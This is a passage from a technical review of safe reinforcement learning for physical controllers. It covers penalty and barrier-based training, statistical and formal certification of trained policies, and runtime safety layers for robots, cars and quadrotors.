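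A 1% budget therefore allows a machine that runs for an hour to spend 36 seconds beyond a limit, and it does not restrict when those seconds occur or how far beyond the limit the machine goes. Setting d to zero would not fix this neatly, because C − d could then never be negative, so the penalty weight would rise after every violation and never fall.

The policies trained this way scored 204 on 3D quadrotor tracking and 2,835 on Walker, close to the scores with the best of the three fixed weights, and they required no search for a weight. But on CartPole tracking they were still unsafe in almost a tenth of episodes, despite staying well within the budget, and on Walker they ended training slightly over budget.

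Part of the trouble is that the multiplier λ reacts late. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that the update rule makes λ a running sum of all past overshoots. It stays high after the policy has become safe, drifts down while the policy is under budget, and is too low when violations return, so training swings between excessive caution and violations. Their method estimates and corrects for the disturbances behind these swings, and it starts with a loose budget that tightens smoothly. In benchmark tests, it cut the violation rate by up to 74%.

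Solving exactly for the best multiplier λ in each round does not help. The objective is linear in λ, so the solution is always at an end of the permitted range, either zero when the policy is within budget or the maximum when it is over. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective so that the multiplier no longer jumps between these extremes. The resulting policies met the average-cost budget in all six settings of one experiment. In several settings of HASARD, a safe reinforcement learning benchmark, they earned more reward than the human baseline at a lower cost. These results are good evidence that training can keep average cost within a budget, but the budget limits only that average.

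### A reward computed from the barrier condition

A penalty for breaking a limit comes late. A car that brakes too weakly gets no penalty until it hits the wall, and the learning algorithm then has to identify which earlier action caused the crash. A reward based on the barrier condition penalises the bad action immediately.

Xu and Alrifaee take ψ, the value of the barrier condition at the policy's own action, and turn it into a clipped penalty:

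penalty = −min(1, max(0, −ψ / ψ_th))

The threshold ψ_th is the size of violation at which the penalty reaches its maximum. For the car 12 m from the wall, ψ is dh/dt + h. With a threshold of 4, braking at 3 m/s² gives ψ = −2 and a penalty of −0.5. Not braking gives ψ = −8, and the penalty is clipped to −1. Braking at 4 m/s² or harder incurs no penalty, so the penalty gives the policy no incentive to brake harder than the condition requires.

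At the intersection, each vehicle gets one penalty for the left road edge, one for the right, and one averaged over all the other vehicles. The safety reward is the mean of the three, and a second reward is given for progress along the route. Progress can therefore still outweigh a safety penalty. If eight vehicles share the intersection, the largest penalty for one step of driving toward a single other vehicle is 1/21, or about 0.05, while a step at top speed along the route earns 0.1.

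Xu and Alrifaee compared this reward with two common hand-made ones in a simulation of model-sized cars with a top speed of 1 m/s. The first penalises short distances to road edges and other vehicles. The second replaces the distance between vehicles with the time until they would collide at constant speed. Everything else in training was identical. Each trained policy then ran for 60 seconds and scored +1 each time a vehicle reached its exit and −1 for each collision, with a deduction for harsh acceleration and jerk. The last column gives the CBF activation degree, which is the correction a safety layer would have made.

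| Reward | Mean score over all settings | Spread (standard deviation) | Best score | Correction needed by best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier reward was much easier to tune. It has one safety setting, while the others have two, and every value that Xu and Alrifaee tried gave a positive score. But with good settings for the time-to-collision reward, the gap between its best policy and the barrier reward's best policy was small.

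The correction measure also favours the barrier reward somewhat, because it tests the policy on the condition the reward trained it to meet. The score does not have this problem, but it combines exits and collisions into one number. A score of 8.5 could mean nine exits and no collisions, or twelve exits and three collisions, with half a point off for rough driving in either case. Xu and Alrifaee conclude that their reward reduces the need for a safety layer, and they claim no guarantee for the policy.

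### Filtering the training runs

Yang, Werner and colleagues go further and propose removing the safety layer after training. Their method, also called CBF-RL, trains the policy in simulation with a safety filter and a barrier-based reward.

In their simplest task, an agent moves through a flat world with round obstacles and chooses its velocity v directly. Let a be the direction in which h grows fastest and b = −αh. The barrier condition is then a · v ≥ b. If the proposed velocity meets it, the simulator executes the proposal. If not, the simulator executes

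v_safe = v + (b − a · v) a / ‖a‖²

which is the smallest change that meets the condition. Take an agent half a metre from an obstacle, with α = 1, whose policy proposes to approach at 1 m/s while drifting sideways. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the drift alone.

The reward still depends on what the policy proposed. One part of it is

exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

which is zero if the filter changed nothing and falls towards −1 as the correction grows. With the σ of 0.5 that Yang, Werner and colleagues used here, a correction of 0.5 m/s costs 0.63 before weighting. Another part depends on the value of the barrier condition at the proposed action. The policy thus gets the consequences of the safe action together with a penalty for having needed the correction.

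The formula replaces the usual optimisation problem, which matters when 4,096 simulations run in parallel. It is also fast enough to run on a robot, so computing time is a poor reason to leave this particular filter off, and unreliable state estimates are a better one.

To measure how much each part contributes, Yang, Werner and colleagues trained policies with both parts, with each part alone, and with neither. They tested each policy in 1,000 random environments and counted reaching the goal as success. The last column gives results with random disturbances to the motion of about 20% of top speed.

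| Training | Success with a run-time filter | Success without one | Without one, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Reward only | – | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% | 55.0% |

When the policy runs alone, almost all of the benefit comes from the reward. Adding the filter to training raised success by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance in 1,000 environments, though the 4.1-point gain under disturbances is less likely to be. Training with the filter but without the reward gave worse results than no safety training, apparently because the policy came to depend on the filter's corrections.

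The first row is some evidence against the view that a well-trained policy needs no safety layer. Even the best policy failed in 7.3% of environments on its own and in 1.0% with the filter on.

### Robots without a run-time layer

Yang, Werner and colleagues also ran their policies on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, with no run-time filter and no further training on the real machine. In one task, the robot had to avoid obstacles even when its operator's velocity command pointed straight at them. A camera located the obstacles, and the recorded values of h show the robot changing its velocity to stay clear. In the other task, the robot climbed stairs without seeing them, using only measurements of its own joints and motion. The barrier for this task was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser.

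The robot climbed steps made from wooden pallets, two kinds of outdoor concrete stairs, and indoor stairs with 30 cm risers. A policy trained without the barrier terms failed on the indoor stairs. The training for stairs also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalized foot impacts, so the barrier terms may not explain all of the improvement.

Yang, Werner and colleagues show on hardware that a policy trained this way can cross an obstacle course and climb stairs without a filter. They report neither the number of real trials nor a success rate, so it is unclear how often the policy would fail.

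*PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Caltech, did report a success count. It trained the same type of robot to dodge balls, with a penalty whenever the most threatened part of the robot's body violated the barrier condition. The robot ran without a filter and saw the ball only through a depth camera on its head. It dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand. With so few throws, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%.

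In simulation, this policy dodged 90% of single throws, against 86% for a policy trained without any barrier term. Training on a more detailed barrier for the whole body and keeping a filter on at run time raised the figure to 97%. A run-time filter gave the best result for every type of camera and throw that Yang, Li and Ames tested. However, the filter used the ball's exact position and velocity, which the simulator supplied but the real robot's vision could not. A safety layer is no use on a machine that lacks the information it needs, which may be the most practical argument for training safety into the policy.

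The same limit on information affects training. When Yang, Li and Ames used the more detailed barrier only as a training reward, success with the fixed camera fell from 86% without any barrier to 83% on single throws, and from 86% to 76% on repeated ones. They suspect that the policy could not see the ball well enough to learn the rewarded behaviour. With a simulated camera that followed the ball, success on repeated throws rose to 90%. The simpler reward lowered success on single throws from 98% to 88% even among policies that received the ball's exact state.

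### What the guarantees cover

*CBF-RL* contains a safety theorem, but it does not apply to the policy that runs alone. It concerns a controller that meets the continuous-time barrier condition in every state, running in a simulator that advances in steps of length Δt. After k steps,

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k · h_0 − μ/(αΔt)

where μ bounds the error from treating h as a straight line within each step. The last term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. The theorem therefore justifies using the simple formula as a filter during training. It also assumes a machine whose velocity the controller sets directly, which is a large simplification of a walking robot.

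Nobody has shown that the trained network meets the condition in every state, and training is no reason to assume that it does, because a network only approximates the behaviour that its reward favours. Yang, Werner and colleagues say that their policies can run safely without a filter, but their evidence is experimental. Yang, Li and Ames state that their barrier reward guides the policy towards the safe set but does not enforce the condition once the robot is in use. Kushwaha and Biron's *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes barrier-based rewards in general as a soft mechanism, under which violations can still occur, particularly early in training or when conditions differ from those in training.

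## The view that a finished controller can be tested or proved safe

Training can make violations rarer, but it does not show how rare they have become. Some researchers therefore look for evidence of safety after training. They freeze the controller, which turns it into a fixed function, and either run it many times to bound its probability of failure or prove mathematically that it cannot fail.

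Neither approach requires anyone to understand why the network chooses its actions or adds computation to the machine. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue for proof because good performance in trials is not enough for cars, robots and power systems. Kushwaha and Biron argue for trials. A safety layer's step-by-step guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine, whereas counting unsafe episodes requires no model.

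### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a frozen controller has an unknown probability r of being unsafe in an episode, and an evaluator runs n episodes from independently drawn starting states. The steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, because each episode counts once, as safe or unsafe. The number of unsafe episodes then follows the binomial distribution:

P(at most k unsafe) = Σ C(n, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k

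Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of n. The probability falls as r rises, because a worse controller is less likely to produce so few failures.

To test the claim that r is below some limit, say 5%, the evaluator puts r = 5% and the observed k into the formula. If the result is at most δ, the controller passes. A controller whose true risk is 5% or more passes with probability at most δ, so with δ = 5% the evaluator can claim 95% confidence. The probability that a particular controller is safe is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many of the controllers tested are unsafe.

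With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, and the requirement becomes

(1 − r)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − r)

For r = δ = 0.05 this gives n ≥ 58.4, so 59 clean episodes are enough. The chance that a controller with a 5% risk gets through all 59 is 0.95^59, or 4.85%. Its chance of getting through 58 is 5.1%, which is above δ.

For small risks, (1 − r)^n is close to e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn is about 3. So n clean episodes support an upper bound of about 3/n on the risk. Claiming fewer than one failure in a million episodes therefore requires about 3 million episodes without a failure.

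The test can also allow some failures if it uses more episodes. The 5% claim needs 93 episodes if one is unsafe and 124 if two are. Longer tests that allow failures are also less likely to reject a good controller. A controller with a true risk of 1% is well within the limit but has only a 55% chance of completing 59 episodes without a failure. In a test of 300 episodes that allows eight failures, the same controller passes more than 99% of the time.

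Hoeffding's inequality gives another bound, which is easier to calculate but looser:

r ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With no failures and δ = 5%, the square root drops to 5% only at 600 episodes, ten times as many as the exact test needs. The gap widens for smaller risks r, because the number of episodes grows with 1/r² instead of 1/r.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean episodes, exact binomial test | Clean episodes, Hoeffding |
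|---|---|---|
| Risk below 5% | 59 | 600 |
| Risk below 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| Risk below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| Risk below one in a million | about 3 million | about 1.5 trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, including quantities that vary far more than a rare failure does. It is useful when the outcome is not simply yes or no. Clement and colleagues used it to bound the average share of steps on which their safety layer accepts the network's plan. They bounded a second average at the same time, how far the running cost differs from that of a conventional controller, so they replaced ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which would raise the 600 episodes to 738. With 3,000 episodes per policy, their bounds lie about 2.5 percentage points from the measured averages. The exact binomial test is better for a count of unsafe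 episodes.

### Looking for rare failures on purpose

If failures are very rare, nearly all test episodes are uninformative. Importance sampling uses them better by drawing more starting states from places where failure seems likely, then correcting for having done so. Each episode gets a weight w, which is how likely its starting state is in ordinary use divided by how likely it is in the test. The estimated failure probability is

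(1/N) · Σ w_i · f_i

where f_i is 1 if episode i was unsafe and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average, because a state that the test draws fifty times too often counts for a fiftieth as much.

Suppose 1% of ordinary starting states lie close to the edge of the safe set, and the controller fails from 10% of those states and from no others. Its failure probability is then 0.1%. An evaluator who runs 1,000 ordinary episodes expects one failure, but has a 37% chance of seeing none.

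If half of the 1,000 episodes are made to start near the edge and the other half are drawn as usual, about 505 in total start near the edge, and about 50 of those fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.505, or 0.0198, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0198 / 1,000, or 0.099%. Its typical error is about 14% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 episodes to be as accurate.

The weakness of this method is that the evaluator has to know which starting states are likely to cause failures. Suppose the controller also fails every time from an unsuspected combination of speed and tilt that makes up 0.1% of ordinary starting states. The true failure probability is now 0.2%. Only the 500 ordinary episodes can reveal the new failure, and there is a 61% chance that none of them does. The estimate then stays near 0.1%, half the true value. If all 1,000 episodes had started near the edge,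 the test could never reveal the second kind of failure, however long it ran. Including some ordinary episodes, which statisticians call defensive importance sampling, leaves a chance of finding it.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turned such an estimate into a bound. They start with a set of starting states that a simplified model predicts to be safe, and ask how often a more realistic simulation fails from them. If a share s of the episodes comes from the suspected region and the rest are ordinary, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − s). With probability at least 1 − δ, the failure probability is then at most

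Z + √(2V · ln(2/δ) / N) + 7W · ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted outcomes. The bound holds even if the suspected region is wrong. The last term pays for this protection, and it is large in small tests. In the example with 1,000 episodes it adds 1.7 percentage points, for a bound of about 1.9%. An ordinary test with one failure in 1,000 would give 0.47%. So importance sampling gives the better estimate here but the worse bound, and its bound becomes the tighter of the two only after about 150,000 episodes.

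To find the suspected region, Dietrich and colleagues fit a statistical model to the results of earlier simulations. The model predicts where failure begins and how uncertain each prediction is. They run most new simulations at uncertain points near the predicted boundary, and some at random points in case there are failures elsewhere.

The first test of the method used a simulated car that has to brake behind another car. The set of supposedly safe starting states assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the car could manage only 3 m/s². In 100 million ordinary simulations, 0.845% of the starting states led to a collision. The model flagged a thin strip along the edge of the set. The gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of episodes, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling, so ten times as many episodes cut the gap by a factor of about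 ten instead of about three.

The second test used a quadrotor with 12 state variables that had to reach a minimum height within a second and stay between two heights. The flagged region missed some failures. With a million episodes and a permitted error of one in a million, the new bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling and a true failure rate of about 1.37%. The improvement is small, partly because only 15% of the episodes came from the flagged region.

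Both controllers in these tests were conventional, but the method uses only the outcome of each episode, so it would work the same way for a neural network. It is less clear how much the method would help with the rarer failures that motivate it, because both systems failed about 1% of the time, which ordinary testing can measure easily.

### Testing several margins in a fixed order

When a controller with a safety layer fails a test, the simplest change is to the margin, the extra amount by which the layer tightens the barrier condition. But each margin leads the machine into different states, so episodes collected with one margin are not evidence about another. Trying several margins also makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. If the risk is just over the limit with each of six margins, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 26%.

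Kushwaha and Biron solve both problems by fixing the order of the tests in advance:

1. Before collecting any test data, choose the acceptable risk, the permitted error δ, the number of episodes n, and a list of numbers by which to multiply the original margin. They used 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.
2. Run n new episodes with the first margin on the list and apply the exact binomial test.
3. If the margin passes, test the next one on new episodes. If it fails, stop.
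4. Use the last margin that passed. If none did, the controller gets no certificate.

The chance of certifying a margin whose risk is above the limit is at most δ, however long the list is. The procedure can certify such a margin only if the first one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The bound holds even if larger margins are not safer and the layer's model is inaccurate.

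Kushwaha and Biron set both the acceptable risk and δ to 5%. A margin then passes a 100-episode test with at most one unsafe episode, a 200-episode test with at most four, and a 300-episode test with at most eight. The permitted share of unsafe episodes rises from 1% to 2.7% because a longer test is less affected by chance. They used 300 episodes per margin and counted an episode as unsafe if it broke any limit that the layer protects.

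Kushwaha and Biron applied the test to 120 policies trained without a safety layer, five from each of three learners on each of eight tasks. Without a layer, 78 passed a single test. After they added a layer and tested the margins in order, 114 passed.

| Learner | Passed as trained | Passed with a layer added |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety training | 12 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| SAC-Penalty | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
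| SAC-Lagrangian | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| All | 78 of 120 | 114 of 120 |

The first column supports testing finished controllers. Most policies with safety training met the 5% limit without a safety layer, and the test identified which ones. Kushwaha and Biron then ran each certified policy for another 200 episodes, and none was unsafe in more than 3.5% of them.

The second column shows how much a layer adds, though it sometimes greatly reduces reward. On the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, policies kept almost all of their reward. On the two running and walking tasks, all ten SAC policies without safety training passed, but their average reward fell from 7,267 to 543 because the layer could keep them under the speed limit only by making them move slowly.

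Kushwaha and Biron also tested 80 policies that had trained with the layer, and 68 passed. Testing a list of margins certified all 20 of the policies that walked or ran, while a single 200-episode test of the original margin would have certified only 6 of them. For the Walker policies trained with SAC, the chosen margins cut the share of unsafe episodes from about 80% to 0.1%, but the average reward fell from 2,546 to 318.

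Testing margins in a fixed order can also reject good controllers. On the cart-pole tasks, the largest margin came first and made the barrier conditions impossible to satisfy together, so the procedure stopped before it reached the smaller margins. Kushwaha and Biron then fixed a second list without the large margins and ran new episodes, and all 20 cart-pole policies passed. Because they wrote the second list after seeing the first one fail, the chance of a wrong certificate across both stages is at most 2δ, or 10%.

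Other policies failed because their risk was too close to the limit. A controller with a true risk of 3% meets the 5% requirement but passes a 300-episode test slightly less than half the time.

### Proving the condition over a region of states

A proof that covers every state in a region can rule out failure there, which even millions of failure-free test episodes cannot do because they only sample the states.

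Checking the network alone is not enough. A proof that its braking command always lies between 0 and 5 m/s², for example, would not show that the car stops in time. As *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, points out, tools that verify a network in isolation cannot establish that the whole control loop stays safe over time. The proof has to combine the policy, the dynamics and the barrier function in a single expression, which for the discrete condition is

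F(x) = h(next state when the policy acts in x) − (1 − η) · h(x)

If F is at least zero at every state in the safe set, the policy always meets the barrier condition, so a proof about single steps covers runs of any length.

F is hard to check because it contains a neural network and there are infinitely many states. Verifiers therefore calculate a lower bound on F that holds for a whole box of states at once.

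Suppose the car is moving towards the wall at 10 m/s, the continuous condition is used with α = 1, and the policy brakes at (21 − d)/2 m/s² when the wall is d metres away, for distances from 11 to 21 m. Then h = d − 10 and dh/dt = 11 − d, so the condition's value, dh/dt + h, is exactly 1 at all these distances. The policy is safe at each of them, but a verifier has to prove this from bounds.

The crudest method bounds dh/dt and h separately. Over the whole range, dh/dt can be as low as −10 and h as low as 1, so their sum is at least −9. This bound is correct but too low to prove safety, because it combines the weak braking at 21 m with the small h at 11 m, and the car can't be at both distances at once. Splitting the range into pieces w metres wide raises the bound on each piece to 1 − w, which is positive when w is less than 1. Halving the range four times gives 16 pieces of 0.625 m, each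 with a bound of 0.375, which completes the proof.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, uses sloping lines instead of constant bounds. It keeps track of the fact that braking weakens as distance grows, and in this example it would find the exact value of 1 without any splitting. Real networks have bends, because their basic unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Where a box of states includes a bend, the verifier encloses the unit's output between two straight lines, which introduces some error. A smaller box contains fewer bends and so gives a tighter bound.

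The full procedure has three stages:

1. Search for a counterexample. Starting from many states at once, the verifier moves each one in the direction that reduces F fastest, while keeping it inside the region. If F becomes negative anywhere, the search has found a state in which the policy breaks the condition.
2. If it finds none, calculate a lower bound on F over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.
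3. Otherwise, split the region and repeat the calculation on each part, searching for counterexamples along the way, until every part has a positive bound or time runs out.

The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means only that time ran out, so a safe controller can get this result if its bounds are too loose. A falsified condition comes with a specific bad state, which developers can add to the training data before trying again.

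The safe set is rarely a box, the only shape α,β-CROWN accepts. Li and colleagues therefore surround the set with a box and prove that each state in the box either lies outside the set or meets the condition.

In many projects the barrier function is also a neural network, because nobody could write a suitable h by hand. The fault may then lie in the barrier rather than the controller. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) introduced what it describes as the first method for showing that a ReLU barrier is invalid. A counterexample to one barrier doesn't rule out that another might prove the same controller safe. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) builds the proof into training. Its training error covers whole sets of states instead of single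 samples, so an error of zero proves that the barrier is valid.

### How large a system can be

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. If each variable needed 16 pieces, as in the car example, two variables would need 256 boxes and 12 would need about 280 trillion. Verifiers avoid much of this work by splitting only where the bound is too loose, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Even so, the general-purpose proofs of 2025 and 2026 are for fairly small machines.

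The higher-dimensional test systems in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) include a cart-pole, with four state variables, and a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, with six. The planar quadrotor is also the neural-controller benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on an annual contest between verification tools. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it, so a successful proof applies to the imitation. Both works verify stability (the controller brings the machine back to a resting point) rather than a barrier condition, but the calculations are similar.

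Another method, reachability analysis, calculates the set of all states the machine could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. Each calculation has to overestimate slightly, and the overestimates accumulate. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, note that such proofs remain limited for systems with many variables and for long runs. They used reachable sets to train their controller, but gave only a statistical guarantee on the result.

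Much larger systems can be proved safe if they have a special structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified systems with up to 13,659 state variables. These systems are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The method also requires that only high values be dangerous, such as too many vehicles on a stretch of road. The worst state in a box is then always its top corner, so the verifier can check corners instead of searching the interior. For a network of 9,000 coupled oscillators, the method produced both a learned controller and the proof in less than seven minutes, using 9,007 simulated steps.

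The same assumptions make the control problem easier than its size suggests. If a higher input can never lower a state variable, and only high values are dangerous, the lowest permitted input is always the safest. The controller never has to decide, for example, whether to swerve left or right around an obstacle. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their benchmarks are models of traffic, oscillators, power grids, interacting populations and protein production. The 9,000-variable result is therefore little evidence that anyone could soon verify a walking robot with a few dozen variables.

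### Proofs with gaps

When researchers can't fully prove that a controller is safe, they sometimes prove part of the claim. In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) did this for neural networks that steer a car along a path. An almost-barrier function meets the barrier condition on all but a small part of the edge of the safe set, which they call the leaking region. They certified 99% of the edge for a simple car model, 86% for a model in which the tires can slip, and 91% in a detailed racing simulator.

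These figures are shares of the edge's area, not probabilities of staying safe. Most runs could leave through the uncertified 1% if the controller tends to steer towards the leaking region, while a controller that never goes there could be safe on every run. The proof is still useful because it shows where the danger is. Qin and colleagues calculate which states could lead to the leaking region within a short time, so that a monitor can alert a human driver before the car gets there.

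The share of sampled states that pass a check is even weaker evidence. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) measured how often learned barriers for a cart-pole met the barrier requirements at sampled states. One design kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in every training run, but its barriers met the requirements at only 75% of the states on average. Even 100% would leave the states between the samples unchecked.

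Controllers that use cameras pose a further problem, because no formula gives the image that a camera will record in a given state. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate such images, with extra inputs for conditions such as lighting and road texture. For each of 2,000 sampled starting states, they used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the vehicle would stay in its lane for a fixed number of steps, whatever images the generator produced. They then applied Hoeffding's inequality to the share of starting states for which the proof succeeded. The guarantee is semi-probabilistic because it covers every image the generator can produce but only a sample of starting states.

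Even if the proof succeeded for all 2,000 sampled starting states, the version of Hoeffding's inequality that Ma and colleagues use would show, with 95% confidence, only that it succeeds for at least 97% of starting states. The exact binomial test would raise that bound to 99.85% with the same data.

Their guarantee also requires every real image to be close to one that the generator can produce. The generator's images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. For tests with a real miniature car, Ma and colleagues adapted the generator using 400 photographs. The proof does not cover a pedestrian or a patch of glare that the generator cannot produce, or anything that happens after the fixed number of steps.

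### What happens when something changes

The main objection to certificates is that they cover only the policy, starting states and dynamics used in the test or proof. Kushwaha and Biron state these limits themselves. How serious the limits are depends on what changes after the test or proof.

A change to the policy is the easiest to handle, since the developer can test the new version. But each test needs new episodes, and every version tested is another chance for a bad controller to pass. If the developer tests 14 versions that are all just over the risk limit, the chance that at least one passes is about even. To keep that chance within the permitted 5% error, the developer can divide the 5% among the 14 tests, which raises the number of clean episodes needed per test from 59 to 110. A policy that keeps learning while in use is harder to certify, because it may change before the test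 is over.

A safety guarantee based on test episodes depends on the starting states used in the test. Kushwaha and Biron's episodes all began well inside the limits, so their certificates do not apply to a robot switched on near a limit. A different mix of the same starting states can also invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a controller fails from 50% of difficult starting states and never from the others. If difficult states make up 4% of starting states in the test but 20% in actual use, the risk of failure rises from 2% to 10%.

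Changed dynamics are the most serious case, since a quadrotor 5% heavier than the one in the test can fail in every episode. Developers can include such changes in the test if they foresee them. Kushwaha and Biron repeated their certification with a randomly chosen condition in each episode: normal operation, delayed actions, biased actions, a heavier machine, a lighter one, or a constant downward force. Of 20 quadrotor policies trained with the layer, 19 passed. No cart-pole policy passed, because the delay alone made about a third of all episodes unsafe.

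A certificate for a mixture of conditions covers only the average over them. In the 3D quadrotor tasks, up to 16% of the episodes with the heavier machine were still unsafe after certification. The heavier machine appeared in a sixth of all episodes, so its unsafe episodes added less than 3 percentage points to the total. An owner whose quadrotor always carries the extra weight would face the full rate of up to 16%. A proof can instead cover every disturbance within a stated range, as Alavi and colleagues did for a traffic network with 1,000 state variables, but the range has to include the disturbances that occur in use.

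Testing the real machine avoids errors in the simulated dynamics, but it is practical only for modest claims. With ten-second episodes, the 59 failure-free runs needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 5% take about ten minutes. The 3 million runs needed for a claim of less than one in a million would take almost a year of continuous running, with no failures and no changes to the controller.

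## The view that a separate safety layer must check every action

A certificate from testing or proof covers one frozen controller, so a developer who retrains the network has to certify it again. Supporters of a separate safety layer want a guarantee that still holds after retraining. They argue by induction that a system that starts in the safe set and meets the barrier condition at every step never leaves the set. This proof depends only on the executed actions, so if a layer outside the policy makes every executed action meet the condition, the system stays safe whatever the policy proposes.

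The guarantee then depends on the safety layer, which can be far simpler than the policy. The network that Hose and colleagues trained to fly a simulated quadcopter has about a million parameters. Its safety check simulates ten steps of a ten-variable model and compares the results with a short list of limits. An engineer can analyse that check with ordinary mathematics, but nobody can tell from the network's parameters what it will do in every state.

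In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody can verify a learning system in advance, even one that happens to be safe, because its behaviour is not yet known and is often random. This argument is weaker for a frozen network, which verification tools can handle if the machine is small enough. But in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) consider those tools impractical for complex spacecraft control.

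A safety layer can also act while the policy is learning, when no certificate exists yet. A policy that learns by trial and error has to try unsafe actions to find out that they are unsafe. On the 2D quadrotor tracking task, Kushwaha and Biron counted 24.5 violations per 1,000 training steps with an adjustable penalty, 13.8 with a fixed penalty and 5.7 with their safety layer.

A separate safety layer still requires some design work for each task. Kushwaha and Biron point out that their method needs barriers and a margin for each task, though no penalty weight. They see this as an advantage because the designer has to write down exactly which limits the layer protects.

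### What the argument assumes

The guarantee holds only under four assumptions:

1. The machine starts in the safe set. If the car doing 10 m/s starts braking 9 m from the wall, no layer can save it, because it needs 10 m to stop.
2. The barrier function is valid, so every state with h ≥ 0 really is within the limits.
3. The layer knows the current state and has a model accurate enough to predict how an action changes h.
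4. At every step, some permitted action meets the condition, and the layer can find it in time.

The fourth assumption does not follow from the second. If h were only the distance to the wall, a car 9 m away at 10 m/s would be within the limits, but with α = 1 it would violate the condition no matter how hard it braked.

Safety layers differ mainly in how they ensure that a safe action is available. Some keep a fallback controller ready, some solve for the action closest to the proposed one that meets the safety condition, and some store a complete safe plan.

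### Switching to a fallback controller

The oldest of these designs has been known since the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. It pairs the complex controller with a simple one that engineers trust, and repeats four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that this action would produce.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the layer executes the proposal.
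4. Otherwise, the layer executes the fallback controller's command.

For the car, the fallback is full braking at 5 m/s². Suppose the policy always proposes 3 m/s² and the layer checks it every tenth of a second. The layer accepts the proposal for the first half second, because the car could still stop in time. Accepting it for one more step would make h negative, so the layer switches to full braking, and the car stops 15 cm from the wall. An action is always available, because the layer never lets the car reach a state where the fallback would fail.

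Fighter jets use a similar design to protect human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes ground collision avoidance systems that compare the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When such a system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

The fallback need not do the policy's job. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a satellite's safe mode, which turns the solar panels towards the Sun and contacts the ground. This preserves the satellite but stops its mission. If a simpler controller exists that can finish the mission, the safety layer can switch to that instead.

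Wabersich and colleagues use a simulated inverted pendulum to show two other weaknesses of switching. Their fallback is a standard linear controller, whose torque is a weighted sum of the rod's angle and its speed of rotation. They calculated an ellipse of states from which this controller keeps the rod within its limits without exceeding the motor's maximum torque of 3 N·m. They then commanded full torque for six seconds, reversing its direction every two seconds.

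The layer kept the rod within its limits throughout. But at the edge of the ellipse it switched rapidly between the two controllers, so the torque jumped back and forth, which can be hard on real hardware. The ellipse was also small, covering only about 17% of the states within the limits by their figures. This is partly because the motor can hold the rod still only up to about 0.15 radians, half the permitted angle. A fallback that recovers from more states would give the policy more freedom.

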